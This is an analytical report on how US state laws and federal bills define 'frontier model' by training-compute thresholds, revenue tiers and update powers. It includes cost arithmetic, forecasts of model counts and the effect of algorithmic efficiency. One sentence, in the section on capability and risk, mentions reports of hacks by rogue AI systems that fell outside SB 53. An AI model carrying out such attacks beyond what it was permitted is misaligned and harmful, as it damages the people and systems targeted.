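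If the new definition copies 9401(3), Congress would change a label in many statutes for no practical gain. If it limits the term to very powerful systems, as the ordinary meaning of "super" suggests, and also replaces the old definition, programmes that Congress created for AI in general could stop covering less powerful systems. Wiley expects the proposal to affect laws on research funding and on NIST's standards work, which cover modest systems as well as powerful ones. Section 238(g) would need its own amendment; otherwise, agencies could end up reporting on SI under one statute and keeping inventories of AI under another.

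## "Frontier model" in US state laws and bills in Congress

Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations outlived his executive order because state legislators had taken it up. California, New York and Illinois have enacted it, and several bills in Congress use it too. Drafters have variously combined the threshold with a minimum training cost, a comparison of performance or a test of the developer's revenue, and who has duties depends heavily on the combination.

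### "Or" and "and" in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 of 2024 would have imposed safety duties on developers of "covered models". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares two definitions of that term. The version the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match a 2024 model above that threshold on common benchmarks. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly amended it repeatedly. In the final text, a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for rented computing.

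Suppose that in 2028 a developer spends $60 million training a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The model passes the compute test, but it performs too poorly to pass the May version's performance test and costs too little to pass the final version's cost test. The May version would have covered the model because passing either of its tests was enough. The final version would have exempted it because a model had to pass both. The second test could therefore only widen the bill's coverage in the May version and only narrow it in the final one.

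The cost floor changed nothing at first, because 10²⁶ operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the total is

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $139 million.

If the price of the same work fell by half, an identical model would cost about $69 million and no longer meet the definition. Only the legislature could have lowered the cost threshold.

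*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the two versions guarded against opposite errors. The performance test was meant to keep the definition from covering too few models as better methods let developers do more with less compute, and the cost floor to keep it from covering too many as large training runs got cheaper. The floor makes sense as protection for small developers, but it is a poor measure of danger, since cheaper chips do not make a model safer.

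The performance test in the May version also had a flaw: a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody could test, because no model on the market in 2024 had passed 10²⁶ operations. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so.

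Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The change from "or" to "and" had made the bill more vulnerable to this objection, since the May version could have covered a cheap model that performed well.

### California, New York and Illinois

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on size but requires much less. Its definition of an "artificial intelligence model", which Counsel Stack reproduces from the state code, comes almost word for word from the OECD and includes the requirement that a system "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". Banks in the EU were unsure whether regression is AI under that wording. The question has no practical effect under SB 53 because its duties apply only to developers of frontier models,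 which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the lender's regression takes about 60 million.

SB 53's revenue test applies to developers, not to models. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report. A "large frontier developer", with annual revenue above $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Two companies that each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations both have frontier models, but if one earns $600 million a year and the other $400 million, only the first needs a plan. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach" and said it was much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53 covers only developers, whereas SB 1047 also placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal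 Framework* notes.

New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, originally resembled SB 1047. It had a cost floor and expressly covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and substituted California's language. Illinois then enacted SB 315 with the same definition.

| Law | Compute and cost | Distilled models | Revenue tier |
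|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 10²⁶ operations | No separate rule | Strictest duties above $500 million a year |
| RAISE Act, before March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million | Covered | None |
| RAISE Act, since March 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No separate rule | Strictest duties above $500 million a year |
| SB 315, Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | No separate rule | Strictest duties above $500 million a year |

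New York widened its definition of a frontier model by removing the cost floor and narrowed it by removing distilled models. Companies that operate in all three states benefit because they can now apply one test. But if a company uses 10²⁴ operations to distill a frontier model into a smaller one, the smaller model now falls outside all three laws, even if it has inherited most of the larger model's abilities.

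An imprecise definition matters less when the duties attached to it are light. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Under such laws, a company does some extra paperwork if the definition is too broad, and the public misses a report if it is too narrow.

### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (June 2026). It defined an AI model as a set of parameter values, calculated through machine learning, that turns input data into predictions. The lender's regression fits that definition, though it uses far too little compute to be a frontier model.

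Their narrower *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must meet three conditions:

- Its developer trained it on a broad data set.
- Its developer designed it for "generality of output".
- It can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

A model that only designs proteins does not meet these conditions, however large it is, so the act has no equivalent of the Biden order's lower threshold for biology. The second condition also depends on the designer's intent, the kind of test that the UN experts on autonomous weapons decided against.

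An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, covered both general-purpose models and models designed for fields such as biology, chemistry and cyber capabilities, but only if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold excluded almost all biological models. The protein model ESM3, for example, used only about a hundredth of the required compute. The bill also required that the model be available to people in the United States, so it would not have covered a model that its developer kept for internal work.

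### Whose training counts

The FRONTIER Act counts compute from the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 53 has almost the same wording. Suppose a hospital downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then uses another 10²¹ operations to train it further on medical records. If the original run counts towards the total, the hospital may have become a frontier developer by adding a tiny fraction of the compute.

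If only a developer's own training counts, a hospital that fine-tunes an open model falls far below the threshold. So does a start-up that uses the same small amount of compute to remove the model's safety training. This reading is more likely to be what the drafters wanted, since counting the original model's training as well would cover thousands of ordinary users of open models. SB 1047 avoided the ambiguity by setting a separate threshold for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. The European Commission's guidelines set theirs at a third of the compute used to train the original model.

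A numerical definition still leaves some questions of scope to whoever applies it. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), one of the design choices California faces in implementing SB 53 is which companies should be subject to such rules.

### Defining the company instead of the model

A law can also attach duties to a company because of the company's own characteristics, an approach called entity-based regulation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, published a proposal for it after finding serious objections to the two usual approaches, rules on uses and rules on models. Supporters of rules on uses argue that these leave developers free to experiment, while supporters of rules on models argue that these spare everyone but developers the burden. According to the proposal, rules on uses can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, as with the EU AI Act and the state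 bills that imitated it.

A threshold based on a company's revenue suits duties that concern the whole organisation. Guarding model parameters against theft depends on the company's computers and staff, and whistleblower protection covers its employees. A company also knows its revenue and can prove it with accounts, whereas tests of a model's abilities are open to dispute. Nor can a company avoid a revenue threshold by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

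Lawmakers have so far used company size as a second test after compute. Anthropic proposed in 2025 to combine thresholds for compute, cost, test performance, revenue and research spending, with an exemption for start-ups. The FRONTIER Act has tiers based on the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency and incident reports |
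| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework and an annual audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessments by a licensed outside body |

Obernolte said the aim was to focus oversight on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

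The spending test addresses a weakness in revenue tests, which miss laboratories that raise billions from investors before they sell anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft applied a revenue threshold even to ordinary "frontier developers". A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have been exempt. The draft required safety frameworks and audits from "large" developers, roughly those with revenue above $500 million a year, according to *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*. Under the July text, every developer above 10²⁶ operations must file at least the basic reports, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes.

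The July text closes only part of the gap, however, because a developer must meet both financial tests to count as "large". A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI but earned nothing meets only the spending test, so it is still not required to have a safety framework or an audit.

Company tests also need a rule about corporate groups, or a rich parent could avoid them by putting its research in a subsidiary with no income. SB 53 counts anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the developer. The FRONTIER Act's version refers to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary the parent owns directly. A court would probably not read it that way, but the drafting slip would let a company's lawyers argue for that reading.

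The more basic objection is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. A start-up with 20 employees might take an open model and train it intensively to find and exploit software flaws. Its revenue would not indicate how much damage that model could do to a power grid. Defenders of entity-based rules can answer that the newest capabilities usually appear first at companies with billions to spend, so rules on those companies will reach most new dangers early. That is a good reason to begin with large companies, but it is less reassuring about later, when distillation and cheaper training let others develop similar capabilities.

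Adding a company test to a compute threshold doesn't help here, because a small firm tends to meet neither. The revenue tiers are better understood as a judgement about who can afford to comply. The strictest duties under SB 53 suit a company with a legal department. Sparing smaller developers is reasonable in a law meant mainly to gather information, but it would be harder to defend in one meant to prevent attacks.

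### A dispute over 10²⁵

A draft federal bill written by Anthropic, which leaked in October 2026, would have treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. That is a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. On 17 October David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, asked whether that was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

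Sacks has a point about the threshold. At the chip prices assumed above, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used almost four times that much compute and is no longer among the most advanced models. But his wider prediction depends on more than compute. Most software companies build on other companies' models and never train one of that size, and an exemption like the one in Anthropic's 2025 proposal would cover many of those that do.

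*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised changes, but it was responding to different critics, safety advocates who had complained that the draft would make it harder to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as conceding that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough", but that reply did not address the compute threshold.

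Sacks thought the bill covered too many developers, and the safety advocates thought it required too little of them. Hashim calls the draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for the outside evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

### Three bills at the end of 2026

By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares their powers. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

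The sponsors describe the bills' targets in broad terms. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous" AI development, which implies that the two always go together. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, presents the SAFE AI Act as federal safety requirements for "frontier artificial intelligence" without giving a numerical threshold.

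| Bill | Stated target | What a covered developer would face |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Foundation models above 10²⁶ operations | Reports, with audits and assessments for larger companies |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced AI | Independent evaluation and possible blocking, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI | Government approval before release |
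| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier AI | Government testing, binding safety standards and liability for harm to others |

These consequences make the scope definition matter much more than it does under SB 53. A developer whose model takes 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations to train must publish a report in California. If the MONITOR Act used the same threshold, that developer could not release the model until the government agreed, while a rival with a similar model at 0.9 × 10²⁶ could release it immediately. A developer just above the threshold would have good reason to train slightly less, or to argue about which operations count.

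The bills also differ on when their requirements apply to a model. The July FRONTIER text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, although it also requires a developer's safety framework to cover internal use. The SAFE AI draft calls for government testing before a company uses a model, even internally. Testing before internal use matters if the danger lies in a model doing the company's own AI research, since the company might never sell such a model.

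According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft would let officials require companies to accept "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Compute is one such input, so the regulator could limit it directly and might also use it to decide whom the law covers. Officials would have to decide which models count as frontier models before anyone has trained them, which is difficult if the definition relies on test results.

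### Who may change the definition

Nearly everyone who has drafted one of these definitions of "frontier model" expected it to go out of date, but they disagreed about whom to trust with updating it.

| Law or bill | Who reviews the definition | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | A state agency, every year from 2027 | The agency for compute thresholds, the legislature for cost floors |
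| SB 53 | A state department, every year | The legislature |
| Senate bill of 2024 | Secretary of Commerce, at least every two years | Congress |
| Hawley–Blumenthal Senate bill | Secretary of Energy | Congress, by joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | An under secretary of commerce, at least every two years | The under secretary, but only to raise thresholds |

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also uses 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary could only make suggestions, because putting them into effect would take a joint resolution, which, like a new statute, must pass both houses and normally needs the president's signature.

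The FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary an instruction that doesn't match the power to carry it out. Officials must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models presenting catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. But they may only increase it. Suppose better methods let developers build, with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a model as dangerous as one that used to need 10²⁶. The instruction would call for a lower threshold, and the officials would have to leave it where it is. (The clause also refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, which in fact have numbers.)

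A rule that only allows increases reassures companies that an agency will not extend the law to them without a vote in Congress, which is roughly what Sacks was worried about. The sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), calls the under secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow". The under secretary's office might struggle to exercise even that authority. According to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, the June draft authorised $100 million a year and special hiring powers for the existing federal AI centre, while the July text creates the new post in little more than a definition.

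Even an agency with money and staff has less freedom to interpret an ambiguous statute than it had a few years ago. From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

The under secretary might decide that a music generator trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can adapt to a "wide range" of tasks and is therefore a foundation model. Before 2024, a court would have asked whether that interpretation was reasonable, and it probably is. Now the court would ask whether it is the best interpretation. Developers could wait years for a ruling, and the court might well side with the European Commission, which treats making music as a single narrow task.

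An explicit power to set a number is easier to defend in court. If Congress says that an official may raise a threshold, a court will mainly check that the official stayed within that power and gave adequate reasons. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulation can clarify a definition in a statute but generally cannot override it. If the statute lets the under secretary "increase" a threshold, the under secretary could not lower it, even on the basis of expertise.

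Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. Licensing every advanced model under the Defense Production Act would very likely be such a matter, but raising a compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations under a clause that expressly allows it would hardly count as one.

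The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep revising it. Each revision could bring new companies under the law. To survive in court, the statute would have to grant this power explicitly and give some idea of which capabilities count as dangerous, though Congress could delegate how to measure them.

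## The case for and against defining by training compute

Some critics of the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ thresholds think the numbers are wrong, and others think lawmakers should stop counting operations altogether. The fullest defences of counting are *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and colleagues. Their argument runs as follows:

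1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable.
2. More capable models tend to pose greater risks.
3. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
4. Outsiders can check the figure.
5. Only well-funded companies can afford so much compute, so the rules spare small developers.
6. Lawmakers should therefore use a compute threshold as a first filter, to decide which models officials look at more closely.

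Pistillo and colleagues call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A model above it gets tested, and the results help determine what the developer must do to make it safe. Neither work proposes that compute alone should decide those requirements.

If a first filter misses a dangerous model, perhaps nobody will examine it, whereas the developer of a harmless model it covers only has to file a notice and run some unnecessary tests. Lawmakers should therefore set the compute threshold low, as long as the duties it triggers are light. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before release, covering a harmless model could keep it off the market.

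### More compute, more capability

For a given training method, a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers add compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. Useful abilities appear less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues cite the development of GPT-3, in which models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until the compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the scores jumped.

Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time. It gets the whole answer right only about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵). If it improves to 90 per cent on each digit, it gets 59 per cent of the answers right, so a steady improvement looks like a leap. Others reply that people often care about the whole answer, just as they care whether a self-driving car crashes. Either way, a drafter who chose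 a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023 could not have worked out which abilities a model trained with that much compute would have.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made a well-known case against such thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a threshold may soon be obsolete. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model of 2023, which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the next year. The 6ND formula and the developers' published figures give

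Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

so the newer model used about a fifth of the compute.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes existing laws. The point about purpose is fair, since a first filter can tolerate some cases like Falcon. It does not address the worry that thresholds will become obsolete, but Heim and Koessler accept much of that worry. They write that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, and they want regulators to update thresholds. Much of the disagreement is about how fast the link between compute and risk will weaken. In 2024 they thought it might weaken gradually, but some later estimates of efficiency gains are hard to describe as gradual.

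### More capability, more risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect more capable models to be riskier. Many abilities have harmful uses as well as good ones. For example, attackers and defenders can both use a model that finds software flaws. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures can do more harm.

Some models are more or less dangerous than their training compute suggests. A huge model that only transcribes speech is not much of a danger, while a modest protein model might be. For the protein case, Heim and Koessler argue that other laws should deal with specialised models. That is reasonable where such laws exist, but nothing has replaced the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biology.

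Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals and power companies have protected themselves. And covering a developer achieves little if the law imposes the wrong duties. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the first hacks by rogue AI systems, including one involving OpenAI. OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under that law, so the gap was probably in the law's requirements, not its compute threshold.

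### An early number that others can check

Estimating compute in advance is mostly multiplication. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. Reaching 10²⁶ would take

10²⁶ ÷ (1.9 × 10²⁰) ≈ 530,000 chip-weeks,

which is 53,000 chips running at full speed for ten weeks. No company does that without planning it. The owner of the chips, often a cloud provider, can confirm how many a customer used and for how long without learning how the model works. Tests of capability have neither advantage.

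There is still no standard way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler are not very worried about this, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30 per cent error equals about ten weeks of growth. That is a good reason for legislators not to worry, but it is less reassuring for a company whose estimate falls just above the threshold.

Advance estimates also work best when a developer trains a model only once. Many now keep training an existing model for months, adding new data or teaching it to reason. A company might honestly forecast 8 × 10²⁵ operations, release the model, and then pass 10²⁶ with a later update.

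### Who can afford it

At the chip prices used earlier for SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expects hardware performance per dollar to improve by only about 30% a year. At that rate, the price of a fixed amount of compute would take almost nine years to fall tenfold, so most start-ups should stay below a 10²⁶ threshold for some time.

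EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks again criticised Anthropic's draft bill, which would set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, on 30 November 2026. He argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on smaller firms, because large laboratories can absorb them. An audit costing $1 million adds about 7 per cent to the cost of a $14 million training run but less than 1 per cent to that of a $139 million run. Sacks also said that leading models are at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

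### How many models will pass

If developers keep spending more on training, a fixed compute threshold will cover more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many by projecting the total compute developers would use for training each year, then dividing it among models of different sizes based on past patterns.

Epoch AI built its forecast in steps:

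1. Estimate the compute in each year's largest training run from the money spent on chips, the performance per dollar and the length of the run.
2. Take the historical spread of models below the largest run, from the few close behind it to the many far smaller ones, and adjust it for how many models are likely to use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.
3. Estimate how many notable models developers will publish that year.
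4. Draw that many models at random from the spread and count how many exceed the threshold.

| Forecast | Threshold | Known models in early 2025 | Projected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 45–148 by the end of 2028 |
| Kumar and Manning | A tenth of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 each year, 2025–2028 |
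| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 (Grok 3, the first) | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

Epoch AI's central forecast of 235 models in 2030 assumes that the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year until then, when its chips and servers would cost about $200 billion. The forecast falls to 61 models with disappointing progress and less investment, and rises to 528 with a boom. The researchers had assumed even more spending, but lowered the figure after working out how much electricity the models would need.

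These totals depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record. It knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, of which only 156 were notable, so its method probably undercounts when a threshold is far below the compute used to train the largest models. It also counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because the developer made R1 by training V3 further. A law that treated each version as a new model would cover more models.

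The forecast implies that the number of models above the 10²⁵ threshold will grow three- to tenfold from its April 2025 count in under four years. A year after that count, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably soon pass the threshold, which is consistent with that growth. Whether the growth would be a problem depends on what officials have to do with each model. The European Commission could read 300 notifications, but it would struggle to check 300 full safety assessments, most of them for models years behind the best.

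### Capable models that stay below

For years, the initial stage of training, called pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99 per cent of its training compute. That made a simple count informative. An article that Epoch AI wrote with contributors from Google DeepMind describes how the link has weakened. (Google trains models that these laws cover, so it has an interest in the matter.)

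Reasoning training is the clearest example. Developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, and it learns to work through problems at length. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 77 per cent. On difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A developer whose model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore make a similar improvement and stay below 10²⁶.

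OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so this comparison is partly guesswork. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They argued that later training usually used about 1 per cent as much compute and that the scaling laws did not describe it. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. Excluding later training therefore barely changed the total, but made it a worse proxy for capability. Later training also stopped being a negligible use of compute, and by 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

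Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer finds a similar change in Anthropic's models in late 2025 and suggests that reasoning models caused it. Others credit AI agents that help with AI research. Either explanation weakens the case for a fixed compute threshold, because capabilities could improve without a proportional increase in training compute.

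Distillation creates a larger gap between compute and capability, because the small "student" model benefits from the training of its large "teacher" without repeating it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the compute. Leading developers now distill routinely, mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Meta, for instance, trained its smaller Llama 4 models using a much larger one.

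Capability also depends on how much compute a model uses when answering and what tools it has. A reasoning model often does better if its user lets it reason for longer, and a coding model does far better with tools for running and correcting its code, such as those in Anthropic's Claude Code. Neither changes the model's training compute. An official who tests a model with little compute could find it harmless and underestimate what a determined user could do with much more.

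According to the Epoch AI article, measuring training compute is still somewhat useful, partly because the most advanced capabilities will probably continue to appear in the models that take the most compute to train. If so, a compute threshold can miss many capable models and still catch the first model with each dangerous ability.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Part of that defence came into question on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by one of Kaplan's colleagues that the figure includes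 reasoning training and other work after pre-training.

A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained any model above that threshold, and it may well have. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶. If he is right, the best models still come from the largest training runs, but the assumption that 10²⁶ separates frontier models from the rest has failed either way.

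Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ for one family of Claude models, but now thinks about a quarter of that is more likely. The figure of 10²⁷ that Sacks had given four days earlier for leading models also looks high for most of Anthropic's. Someone with access to a company's records can check its training compute, but outsiders evidently cannot do so from prices and published results.

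The disclosure unsettles the forecasts for 10²⁶ in particular, because forecasters have to rely on outside estimates when developers keep their figures secret. The size of the error is easy to bound if growth continues as before. If every estimate were four times too high and the largest runs grew 4.6 times a year, the forecast numbers would arrive late by

ln 4 ÷ ln 4.6 ≈ 0.9 years,

or about 11 months. The delay would be longer if developers were relying on better algorithms in place of larger runs, which would slow the growth itself. Epoch AI had deliberately left algorithmic progress out of its forecast because there was little evidence about how it affects investment. Anthropic is only one company, however, and others may train less efficiently.

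The forecasts for 10²⁵ are much more reliable, because a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁶ is above that threshold either way. The case that France and Germany made for raising the AI Act's threshold is also weaker, because if the Commission moved it to 10²⁶, the presumption of high-impact capabilities would no longer apply to most of the Claude models released in 2026, some of which were among the best in the world.

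Some proposals for international agreements face a similar difficulty. They would have inspectors monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN fears that if strong models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, which nobody has established.

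### Better methods and a fixed number

Suppose a capability takes C₀ operations today and training methods become g times more efficient each year. After t years the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

operations. The requirement has fallen tenfold when gᵗ = 10, which gives t = ln 10 ÷ ln g. An estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts g at about 6. They combined many benchmarks into one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same tests. With g = 6,

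t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years.

Other estimates are lower. Pistillo and colleagues cite research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, and Epoch AI estimates a gain of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

| Source of estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed after three years for what took 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
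| Epoch AI, low end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Pistillo and colleagues | 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, high end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years | 6.7 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a threshold of 10²⁶ chosen for a particular dangerous capability would be almost six times too high after three years. At the fastest, it would be more than 200 times too high, and a training run that produced the capability would cost well under $1 million at the same chip prices.

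The fast rates probably overstate how quickly a capability becomes available to small developers. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a rate measured on the largest models would be too high for someone with a small budget. In a hypothetical example from Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), a new design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵. However, distillation can give small developers a capability sooner, since it lets them imitate a large model without having trained it.

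Improving methods are a reason to lower thresholds, but Heim and Koessler point out that there are also reasons to raise them. Officials may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, or may not have the staff to oversee hundreds of them. The right direction depends on the law's purpose. If a law is meant to cover models with a given dangerous capability, and methods improve sixfold a year, its threshold should fall from 10²⁶ to 4.6 × 10²³ in three years. If it is meant to cover the leading models, and the largest run grows 4.6 times a year, the threshold should rise to about 10²⁸ over the same period, about 21,000 times the first figure. US officials never quite settled the same question for exported computers. The FRONTIER Act's clause that allows only increases is sensible if the aim is to cover the leading models, but useless if the aim is to cover models with a given dangerous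 capability.

### Repairing the threshold

Lawmakers could set the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning find that a threshold of one-tenth would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which a small agency could manage. The count would also be less sensitive to the kind of error that Anthropic revealed. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the same models would still meet the threshold.

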